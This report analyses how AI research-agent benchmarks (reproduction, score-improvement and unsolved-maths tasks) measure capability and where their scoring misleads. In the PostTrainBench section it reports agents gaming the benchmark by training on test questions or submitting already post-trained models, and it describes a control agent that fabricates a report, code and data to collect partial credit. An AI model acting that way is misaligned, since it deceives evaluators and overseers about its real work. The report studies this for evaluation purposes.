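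Some failures come from simple mistakes. In one task, the agent had to simulate eight antennas inside a smartphone. Huang reports that GPT-6 Astra's simulations converged and matched some of the paper's figures, but the simulated shape didn't use one key dimension, which Astra had copied correctly into a parameter file. In another antenna task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash corrected the direction of a port after its last full run and didn't run everything again. It also left out a square in a formula, and got zero for validation. In both cases the software still ran and produced numbers, so the agent has to check what the numbers refer to.

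Longer runs didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 373 turns on average and scored 45%, while Fable 5.1 took 113 and scored 58%.

PaperBenchX has no human baseline. Building and checking each task took about ten hours of doctoral-level work, which shows that the tasks are feasible but not how often a specialist would pass 90% under the agents' time limits (median seven hours). Strict grading might fail many competent people too. Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev but averaged 47% on PaperBenchX and fully reproduced only 5 of 93 tasks. Some of this drop comes from the change of field and software, and some from the requirement that the experiment run and support the claim.

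### Running the same tasks with less help

Benchmarks differ in both the help they give agents and the difficulty of their tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of help. Four sets of experiments avoid this problem by varying only the help an agent receives on the same tasks.

CORE-Bench has three difficulty levels for each paper. At the easy level, the agent gets the code's output and only has to find the answers in it. At the medium level, it gets a ready-made software environment and instructions for running the code. At the hard level, it has to install the required software and work out how to run the code.

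SciCode tests scientific programming. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 80 problems from research in fields such as physics, chemistry and biology, and split them into 338 smaller steps. The model writes a function for each step, and tests check the output. In one condition, the model also gets scientists' notes on the relevant theory and formulas.

ScienceAgentBench (Chen, Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) has 102 data-analysis tasks from published papers, and the agent writes a program for each. An optional short note from an expert explains terms or recommends a method or software tool.

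The NanoGPT tasks come from a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) turned successive records into 19 tasks. The agent starts with the code of one record and has to match the speed of the next. It may get no hint, or it may get a description of the improvement in the form of pseudocode (an informal outline of the program), text or a miniature paper. The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers. If the record fell from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9.2, it has recovered 0.8 of the 2 minutes, or 40%.

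| Tasks and model | What the extra help consists of | Less help | More help | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, GPT-4o | Ready-made software environment and instructions for running the code | 21% | 58% | +36 |
| CORE-Bench, GPT-4o | Finished output, so no need to run anything | 58% | 60% | +2 |
| SciCode, single steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Scientists' background notes | 26.0% | 35.4% | +9 |
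| SciCode, whole problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Scientists' background notes | 4.6% | 12.3% | +8 |
| ScienceAgentBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Expert's note on terms, methods or tools | 32.4% | 34.3% | +2 |
| NanoGPT, best agents | Detailed description of the improvement | about 20% at most | a little under 50% | roughly +25 |

Installing software accounts for the largest difference, and it is tedious but hardly the intellectual core of research. Once GPT-4o had a working environment, also giving it the code's finished output barely helped, so running the code was no longer the obstacle. It still failed 40% of the tasks that only required finding results in existing files.

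Help also made little difference on ScienceAgentBench. The change from 32.4% to 34.3% is two tasks out of 102, well within noise. One plausible reason is that the basic instructions already stated the goal and the required output. Another is that recommending an unfamiliar tool can backfire, because the agent has to get it working when a familiar one might have been enough.

SciCode's notes had a moderate effect on single steps but almost tripled the number of whole problems solved, though only from 3 to 8 of the 65 in the test set. Even without the notes, the model received each problem already broken down into steps, and working out those steps is often a substantial part of solving a problem.

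The NanoGPT hints come closest to supplying a research idea. Without a hint, the agent has to think of an improvement itself, and it recovered little of the speed-up. Even with a detailed description of the idea, the best agents recovered less than half of the speed-up, so implementation was also a bottleneck. If this held in general, people who think that AI lacks only good ideas would be too optimistic about its ability to do the rest of the work.

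These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the value of a given kind of help can change quickly. Opus 4.5 scores 78% on CORE-Bench's hard level, higher than GPT-4o scored when given the finished output. A ready-made environment added 36 points to GPT-4o's score but can add at most 22 to Opus 4.5's. The NanoGPT and SciCode differences may have shrunk too.

A more basic limitation is that every experiment gave the agent the question and the measure of success. Even with "no help" on a NanoGPT task, the agent knows that the goal is faster training, that a faster method exists, and how the result will be measured. The differences in the table therefore don't estimate how an agent would do if people supplied nothing. They show that some fairly small pieces of help improve results a lot and others hardly at all, and it would have been hard to guess which in advance.

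### From single steps to a finished project

An agent can earn high partial credit but rarely finish a project, because finishing requires every step to succeed. If a project has ten independent steps and the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To finish 90% of such projects, it would need to succeed at about 99% of steps.

Bragg and colleagues measured both quantities in AstaBench, a suite of 11 benchmarks for research assistance. In its end-to-end tasks, the agent gets a research question in language processing or another area of AI and a detailed description of how to investigate it. One question is whether prompts that work well for large language models also improve smaller ones. The agent has to run the experiment and submit a report, its code and any data it produced. A language model then checks these against the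 task's rubric, which typically lists 10 to 15 required steps.

| Agent | Average share of steps completed | Tasks with every step completed |
|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda | 70.5% | 0 of 40 |
| Asta CodeScientist | 65.3% | 2 of 40 |
| Faker | 39.2% | 0 of 40 |

On a harder set of 40 tasks, Asta Panda and Asta CodeScientist each completed every step of one task. Bragg and colleagues point out that a system with a 70% chance of completing each step would have about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of completing all ten steps of a task.

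Faker is a control that does no research and instead prompts GPT-4.1 to invent a report, code and data that look like a successful project. It scored 39.2%, while GPT-5 scored 30.0% by attempting the work in a simple harness, although the uncertainty on the GPT-5 figure is large. An agent that accomplishes nothing can therefore earn substantial partial credit on this rubric. Completing every step was much harder to fake, which is a good reason to use strict thresholds like the one in PaperBenchX.

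All these agents used 2025 models, and Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) has since added stronger ones, including GPT-5.5. The scores are better evidence of how errors accumulate than of what agents can do now.

More recent figures come from ARE-bench, which Lin and colleagues built from 75 requests that researchers made to AI agents in the middle of their projects. The agent receives the request, a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, and the project folder as it was at the time, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. Each task has about 16 yes-or-no checks. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92.7% of checks on average and passed every check on 66.2% of tasks.

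If the checks were independent, a 92.7% pass rate per check would leave only about 31% of tasks with no failures. The real figure is twice that because failures cluster in some attempts, while many attempts have none. Multiplying the pass rates is too pessimistic here because it treats the steps as independent, whereas an agent that understands a project is likely to get most of them right.

The seriousness of the remaining failures depends on how easily someone can find them. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's 76 failed attempts, 47 missed only one or two checks. A missing table is easy to spot. But when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repaired a program that analyzes 3D scans, it replaced a component that combines information from neighboring points with one that processes each point separately, and kept the old name. A researcher who checked only for a component with that name would have missed the change and might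 have published results for a different method.

The agents were especially bad at following decisions and requirements that the current request didn't repeat. Three models passed about 69% of tasks when the checks covered only the explicit request and general professional standards. When Lin and colleagues added checks for earlier decisions and for requirements in the project's files, pass rates for the same work fell to between 28% and 40%. Any extra checks would lower an all-or-nothing score, so not all of this drop is due to poor use of context. But two models that almost tied on the narrower checks were 12 points apart on the full list, so the added checks did pick up a real difference between them.

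On ARE-bench, agents met every check for experimental design on 59% of the tasks that involved it, and every check for code on 71% of the tasks that involved coding, averaged over seven models. The number of checks per task was similar, about 6.5 for design and 6.8 for code. This is some evidence that design is harder for current agents than coding, even when a researcher has already set the direction.

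### The case for reproduction benchmarks

Reproduction is real scientific work. Researchers reproduce results to check them, to learn a method, or to get a baseline for a new one. Papers leave out many details, so whoever reproduces one has to choose any missing numerical settings, software and data, and notice when a choice was wrong. An agent that could do this reliably would be useful even if it never had an original idea, because many published results have never been independently checked.

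Reproduction tasks are easier to grade than open-ended research because the target result is known. If others have already reproduced a published result, graders can usually tell whether an agent has reproduced it and, if not, where it went wrong, whereas specialists may disagree for years about whether a new theory is any good. For this reason, Wu and colleagues argue that AI should be able to reproduce known science before people trust it to discover new science.

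This argument is persuasive for experimental work. An agent that simulates the wrong antenna when the paper gives the dimensions would presumably make similar mistakes with an antenna of its own, and would have no published figures to check its results against. The argument is weaker where a result can be checked without repeating the work that led to it. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, so an agent could contribute to mathematics even if it were very bad at simulating antennas.

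Even in experimental fields, the ability to reproduce a paper is at most a necessary condition for open-ended research. A high score would show that the agent can carry out a sound design someone else chose. In the earlier formula, that raises only the execution factor and part of the factor for reading results. A low score is more informative, because weak execution limits the whole project however good the ideas are.

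CORE-Bench and PaperBenchX include only results that people have managed to reproduce, so when an agent's result differs from the paper's, the right response is always to keep looking for its own mistake. Outside these benchmarks, the paper is sometimes wrong, and showing that may be the most valuable thing a replication can do. An agent trained to match published figures could score well on these benchmarks and be poorly suited to finding out which figures to doubt.

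## Tasks that ask an agent to improve a given score

In some benchmarks, an agent's task is to raise a given score as far as it can, so it can outdo the people whose work it starts from. In a reproduction benchmark, by contrast, an agent can't earn more credit once it matches the published result. People supply the problem, the data, a metric, a time limit and usually some working code, and the agent decides what to change. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, has no pass mark. An agent that already has a correct program can keep earning credit by making the program faster or its forecasts more accurate.

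### The loop of trying changes

The agent's work usually follows a loop:

1. Run the starting solution and record its score.
2. Choose a change that might raise the score.
3. Make the change and run the experiment.
4. Compare the new score with the best one so far.
5. Keep the change if the score went up, and otherwise go back to the best version.
6. Return to step 2 until time runs out or further attempts seem pointless.
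7. Submit the best version, which a program then scores, preferably on cases that the agent hasn't seen.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, describe a run of this sort. Their benchmark tests post-training, the stage of development that turns a model trained only to continue text into a useful assistant. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one graphics processor to make Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, better at HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The log shows these steps:

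- The agent measured the starting score, which was 0% on 20 exercises.
- It searched for training data, wrote a training program and added a filter to remove examples that resembled the HumanEval exercises.
- It began training on 203,178 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the run was 38% complete and timed out.
- With just under four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this time the training finished. The model then got 28.7% of 150 exercises right.
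- With 48 minutes left, it trained on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%.

The first training run would have taken nearly 15 hours, longer than the limit allowed. A trial of a few minutes would have shown this and saved more than half of the agent's time. The agent recovered well, but it had time for only two more attempts.

The fifth step of the loop has a statistical problem, because an agent that keeps whichever version scores best is partly selecting for luck. Suppose an agent tries ten versions of a model, all with a true success rate of 37%. On 150 exercises, the standard error of each score is about 3.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about six points too high on average. The real effect is usually smaller, because every version attempts the same exercises and the errors are correlated. In AutoResearchExam, a benchmark of 29 machine-learning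 tasks from the company Bespoke Labs, agents can see their score on one set of data, but a hidden set determines the result.

MLE-bench was an early benchmark of this type. It consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. A program scores the agent's predictions with the contest's own metric and compares them with the human leaderboard. Contestants often publish their methods, so a model may have seen solutions to old contests in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Success on old contests also doesn't always carry over to newer problems. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested ML-Master, a system with state-of-the-art results on MLE-bench, and found that it did poorly on the paper's own tasks.

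### RE-Bench and its common scale

RE-Bench has seven problems in machine-learning engineering, and its designers wanted to compare agents with human experts under the same time limits. One problem might measure running time and another a model's error rate, so the results need a common scale. RE-Bench counts the starting solution as 0 and a reference solution as 1:

normalized score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

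In an invented example, the starting program takes 10 minutes and the reference program takes 4. If the agent's program takes 5.5 minutes, its normalized score is (5.5 − 10)/(4 − 10) = 0.75. A 3-minute program would score 1.17, and a 13-minute program would score −0.5. Getting from 10 minutes to 7 earns as much credit as getting from 7 to 4, though the second improvement is probably harder, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the agent has done half the work.

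Other benchmarks use different scales, and the choice can completely change how a result looks. Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the reference score. In one of their tasks, an image classifier has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The best run by their GPT-5 agent reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for the reference method, so the ratio is 0.91. But the agent had received code for an earlier method that reached 86.75%. On RE-Bench's formula, with that earlier method as the starting solution, the same run scores

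(80.42 − 86.75)/(88.01 − 86.75) ≈ −5.0

An agent that submitted the earlier method unchanged would have had a ratio of 0.99. A ratio near 1 can therefore look like near-expert performance even when the agent has done worse than the earlier method.

### Why the time limit matters

The human experts who tried RE-Bench had eight hours per problem and were told to get the highest score they could. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) sets the pass mark for agents at the average score of the experts who spent between seven and nine hours. With a two-hour limit, the pass mark would probably have been much lower, because people need time to read unfamiliar code that an agent can read in minutes.

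Suppose an expert scores 0.2 after two hours and 0.8 after eight, while an agent scores 0.5 and 0.6. The agent wins easily at two hours and loses at eight. Both results are valid, but the two-hour comparison mostly measures how quickly each gets started, while the eight-hour comparison gives more weight to what each does after the obvious improvements run out.

The length of each experiment also affects how much an agent gains from working quickly. If a training run takes 30 minutes, an expert who needs an hour to plan each run can complete five in eight hours, while an agent that plans in five minutes can complete 13. If each run takes three hours, both can complete only two, so the agent's speed gives it almost no advantage. Results from tasks with short experiments may therefore overstate what agents would achieve in fields where experiments take days.

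More time doesn't always help agents. The GPT-5 agent in ResearchGym typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent the rest of its time on retries, debugging and similar experiments. In AutoResearchExam, which lasts 24 hours, the ranking of models depends on when they are compared. The human experts in RE-Bench could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, so the benchmark doesn't compare AI with unaided people.

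### ResearchGym: 1 success in 15 attempts

Garikaparthi and colleagues built ResearchGym from five papers, chosen from 1,387 that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. For each paper, they kept the data, the scoring program and the code for earlier methods, but removed the paper's new method. The agent has to devise a method that beats the earlier ones. Each of the five tasks has a primary sub-task and several others, usually with different data or settings, for a total of 39 sub-tasks.

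GPT-5 attempted each task three times in a fairly simple harness, with 12 hours and $10 of model usage per attempt. It beat the strongest earlier method on the primary sub-task in 1 of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average.

The one success is less clear than it sounds. The task was to identify which parts of a time series, such as a medical recording, account for a model's prediction. The paper had used two versions of its main metric, and higher is better on both:

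| Method | Version A | Version Z |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method | 0.448 | 0.573 |
| The paper's new method | 0.463 | 0.602 |
| GPT-5's best run | 0.589 | 0.525 |

GPT-5 easily beat the paper's method on one version and lost to the earlier method on the other. The reported improvement of 11.5% is the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss. The choice to average the two numbers determined whether the agent had succeeded, because a rule requiring a gain on both would have made the result 0 of 15.

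The agent's poor results were only partly due to a lack of good ideas. In a separate test, it received a short description of the withheld method's main idea. On the image-classification task, the hint made no real difference (78.5% accuracy, versus 80.4% in its best run without it). On a task about splitting materials-science text into units that a model can process, the hint raised the agent's score from 0.49 to 0.83 of the reference score, which was still worse than the earlier methods. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the idea and made a sensible plan, but the part of its program meant to generate training data never produced any, and the agent finished at about 2% of the reference score. The NanoGPT hints had a similar limit.

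The agents also managed experiments badly. When Garikaparthi and colleagues let the agent run several jobs at once, it launched three, saw their logs were empty, assumed they had failed and canceled them after 52 minutes. Completion fell to 11.2% with this ability, although running jobs in parallel should in principle have given the agent more attempts.

Its attempts were also very similar. Across more than 20 runs on the image-classification task, the methods had different names, but all of them combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing whatever mattered for the old categories. The runs are therefore closer to a single attempt than to the independent attempts in the earlier formula.

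### REE: better than the experts on most problems

Nine months later, another benchmark produced very different results. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) drew 100 problems from active research in 23 scientific domains, and domain experts reviewed each one. An agent gets a working starter solution and up to 12 hours to improve it. The benchmark compares the result with an established expert solution evaluated under comparable conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. On average, both passed it within the first two hours. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined methods that the field already used.

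EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) adds that hidden test cases determined the final score and that each agent attempted each problem only once. Of Claude Opus 5.5's 86 wins over the expert solutions, 72 were by more than five points. The other two agents, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, beat the expert solutions on 67 and 61 problems, respectively.

The two benchmarks use the same basic design, but they differ in several ways that could affect the results:

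| | ResearchGym | REE |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GPT-5 in a fairly simple harness | Four agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Tasks | 5 AI research projects with 39 sub-tasks | 100 problems from five areas of science |
| Starting point | Code for earlier methods | A working starter solution |
| Result to beat | The strongest earlier method | An established expert solution |
| Limits | 12 hours and $10 of model usage | Up to 12 hours |
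| Successes | 1 of 15 attempts | 86 and 81 of 100 problems |

Chance can't explain the gap. If the 15 ResearchGym attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 32% would produce at most one success less than 2.5% of the time. Three attempts at the same task are not fully independent, so the uncertainty should be larger, but 86% is still far above 32%.

The $10 limit is also a weak explanation, at least for GPT-5. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another $10 and 12 hours, and the results didn't improve. A newer model might make better use of the money.

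The models are a more likely cause, since GPT-5 is about a year older than Claude Opus 5.5. But newer models don't all do well on such tasks. On *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a set of six AI engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded the human-built reference every time and had an overall index of 1.25. The other ten agents averaged 0.60, and six of the 11 scored zero on one of the tasks. The best agent's result is therefore a poor guide to what agents in general can do.

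The difficulty of the targets probably matters too. ResearchGym's earlier methods were often close to the best published result, and on the image-classification task the gap was only 1.3 percentage points. In REE, even the weakest of the four agents beat the experts on 61 problems, which suggests that many of the expert solutions left room for improvement. An "established" solution may be one that specialists trust and understand, rather than the one that would score highest after 12 hours of work on that metric. Its score also stays the same however long the agent works, whereas in RE-Bench a longer time limit helps the human experts as well.

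Adapting established methods worked in REE but mostly failed in ResearchGym. This could be because newer models adapt them better, or because ResearchGym's papers had already used the easy combinations. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on ResearchGym, or GPT-5 on REE, would help distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, the best interpretation is that newer models account for much of the difference, and that 86% is not an estimate of how often they would beat a strong new paper.

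### PostTrainBench: ten hours to train a model

PostTrainBench is useful here because people have run successive models on the same tasks. It gives agents less help than ResearchGym or REE, with no starting code, training data or suggested settings. Each task pairs one of four small base models with one of seven target benchmarks, including GSM8K, GPQA and HumanEval, and the agent has ten hours for each of the 28 combinations.

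The overall score is a weighted average. Each target benchmark's weight is proportional to

1/(official model's score − base model's score)

The official models are the versions that the developers post-trained themselves. The formula gives more weight to benchmarks where official post-training raised scores less. Function calling, in which the model must write a correct command for another program, gets about 7% of the weight, while a set of competition mathematics problems gets about 23%.

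At launch, the base models averaged 7.5% and the official models 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. RE-Bench's formula gives (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36, so the agent closed about a third of the gap between the base and official models.

Rank and colleagues also tested the base models with a few worked examples in the prompt and a simpler format. This raised the average to 18.1% without any training, an increase about two thirds as large as the agent's. One reason is that base models often fail to answer in the required form. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, scored 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would earn 25%. Some of the agents' gain therefore probably came from teaching the models how to present an answer, which is useful but easier than teaching them science.

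Later models have scored much higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%. Under the same ten-hour limit, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, or 0.58 on the scale from base to official models. This comparison is better evidence of progress than the one between ResearchGym and REE, because the tasks and targets stayed the same.

In a few cases, agents beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google wanted a general assistant that could also write, reason and answer in many languages, while the agent could ignore everything except function calling. Rank and colleagues make this point and describe the results as early evidence of automation for focused hill-climbing. The developers had an advantage too, because they used far more computation.

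Some agents broke the rules to raise their scores, either training on test questions or submitting a model that the developer had already post-trained. When a language-model judge detected a violation, the run got the base model's score.

GPT-5.5 has two entries on the public leaderboard. In one, a person prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped before the ten hours were up. The benchmark's normal rules allow no human interaction, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page. A prompt to keep going contains no advice about what to try, and a simple program could send it. But it takes a research decision away from the agent, because knowing when to stop is part of the work. If the agent stops with hours left and a poor result, the person who restarts it has noticed something the agent missed. The prompted entry is a fair test of how well GPT-5.5 can train models under supervision,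 while the other is closer to a test of how well it can do so alone.

### Automated searches by agents

Developers have also used this design outside fixed benchmarks, directing many agents or long searches at one metric. Kirgis and colleagues list several such projects from 2026. In one, agents searched for faster ways to train a NanoGPT model and beat the project's human baseline. In another, agents improved the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop, and an outer loop kept the changes that scored better on separate benchmarks.

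The apparent jump from the earlier tests to the NanoGPT result may partly reflect a difference in the tasks. In the earlier tests, agents had to find the improvement behind one particular record, and without hints they recovered at most about a fifth of the human speed-up. The 2026 agents instead ran a large-scale search over training configurations. Such a search heavily favors agents, because they can run experiments day and night and each result comes back as a number. It's impressive that agents can now win this kind of contest, but it's also the kind they should be expected to win first.

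MLS-Bench comes closer to requiring a new method. Agents have to improve the methods in existing machine-learning systems, and a program compares the results with expert baselines. Kirgis and colleagues consider it the closest of these benchmarks to their own work on open-ended questions, but agents may edit only a narrow part of each system. This restriction makes it easier to tell whether a better method caused the gain, but it also means the agent doesn't have to work out where to look.

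### Choosing experiments but not the question

Score-improvement tasks test decisions that exams and most reproduction tasks leave out. The agent has to decide which changes to try, in what order, and how long to spend on each. It also has to tell a real gain from noise and notice when an approach has stopped working. The 15-hour training run and the 20 near-identical methods show that these decisions are hard. An agent that makes them well has a real research skill, which could be worth a lot of money in any field with a good metric.

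People still choose the question and the measure of success. Garikaparthi and colleagues selected papers that allowed objective scoring and left room for creativity. They put each withheld method back into its package and confirmed that it roughly reproduced the published result. The agent therefore had a guarantee that a better method existed, as in the NanoGPT tasks.

Xuan nevertheless calls the problems in REE "open-ended", which is reasonable if the label refers to the method, since the agent can take any approach and no answer key lists the right one. Many human papers have the same form, including the five behind ResearchGym, whose authors proposed a method and showed that it beat earlier ones. But those authors also had to decide that the problem was worth months of work and that the metric measured what they cared about. In the sense used here, REE consists of guided tasks with an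 open choice of method.

The choice of metric matters most when the real goal is hard to measure. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, want to know whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. One way to study this is to have a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one and measure the stronger model's performance. Kirgis and colleagues describe a 2026 project in which parallel agents worked on this problem and did better than people in a limited comparison. The agents found better training methods, but people had the idea of using a weak model in place of a human supervisor. If a weak model makes different mistakes from a person, a method could raise the score and still fail with human supervisors, and an agent that looks only at the score couldn't detect this.

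## Unsolved problems whose answers can be checked

An AI system can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Unsolved problems can therefore test whether high benchmark scores only reflect learned answers, as long as someone can check new solutions. Checking is easiest in mathematics because proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems, so their abilities can't come from recall alone. Finding out how often they failed and how much people helped is harder.

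### FrontierMath Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogs them online, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how Epoch AI tests a model on them:

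1. The agent receives a conjecture written in Lean and must prove either the conjecture or its opposite.
2. It has programming tools and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but no internet access and no human help.
3. It gets one attempt, which ends when it has a valid proof, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours.
4. A separate program checks that the agent has proved exactly the given statement, that it hasn't added assumptions, and that every step follows.

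One of the problems dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. The problem is to find how small the largest number can be in such a set of *n* numbers. Powers of two give 0.5 × 2^*n*, and the best earlier construction gave about 0.22 × 2^*n*. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch tested before its release, disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^*n*.

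In the official run, Astra got credit for 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. One of the four was Claude Fable 5, which had scored 88% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers. Skill at such problems evidently doesn't guarantee success on unsolved ones.

The gap probably exaggerates the difference in mathematical ability, because the agent also has to write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before it finished the Lean code.

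### Success rates and the number of attempts

Two successes in 68 attempts is a rate of 2.9%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. At $300 per attempt, each solution cost roughly $10,000.

Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000:

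| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets with distinct totals | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: infinite networks that are nearly bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside larger networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: networks that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
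| 56 others that Astra tried at least twice | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | – |

Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on selective reporting: "Successes are announced and failures are not." If Epoch had published only the cheapest success on each of the five problems, Astra would have seemed to solve important open problems for about $300 each, since those five runs cost $1,586 in total. The full cost was about 140 times as high, or $44,000 per problem solved.

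An average success rate can also mislead. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, or about 7%. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, Astra would almost never solve Problem 74 in all six attempts, as it did. Success depends mostly on the problem, so the choice of problems strongly affects the success rate. Extra attempts mattered most for Problems 548 and 571, each of which Astra solved in only one of three attempts.

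Even the official score involved a judgment about cost. Astra disproved Problem 1 during the official run, but doing so cost $405. Epoch had metered the run at another model's prices, which were about half of Astra's, so the spending limit was looser than intended. When Epoch applied Astra's real prices, the disproof no longer counted. At the lower prices, the score would have been 3 of 68.

Recall of existing proofs can't explain these solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the tested models have published knowledge cutoffs earlier than any solution to the 68 problems. On a first inspection, Bloom and Adamczewski also found three distinct arguments among Astra's four proofs of Problem 126, whereas a memorized proof would presumably come out much the same each time.

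The models may still be recombining known techniques, as human mathematicians often do. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. They also note that experts need time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

Epoch reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. The solutions don't give a comparable success rate because they came from different systems with different budgets, and the number of failed attempts is unknown.

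### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. All came from an internal model that the public couldn't use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time each.

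Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate because one family may answer several problems and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. The figure is still more informative than what OpenAI disclosed about its ten mathematical results in August. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged failures on other major problems then, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many.

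Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version when Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) described the collection. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error, which left 719, and revised 14 more. These corrections don't establish an error rate, because specialists need months or years to check major results.

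The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but that the group did not endorse the findings. A valid Lean proof leaves little reason to doubt a theorem as long as the Lean statement matches the original problem, but manuscripts without one can only be counted as claims.

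OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. If so, the model had very little guidance beyond the problem. But OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem, and a valid proof shows that a theorem is true, not how many times somebody prompted the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argued that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

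### Navier–Stokes: two different proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they do if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

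A successful Lean check leaves people with one essential job, which is to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. It also doesn't show that a separate written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a simple claim:

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The claim was true and the code passed, but the written proof was still wrong.

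Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, which makes it weaker, and its proof takes a different route. In another step, both the bound and the argument differ.

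The critics don't claim that the written proof is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the dispute is mainly about the explanation. Mathematicians want to know why a result is true, and they would normally look for that in the written paper.

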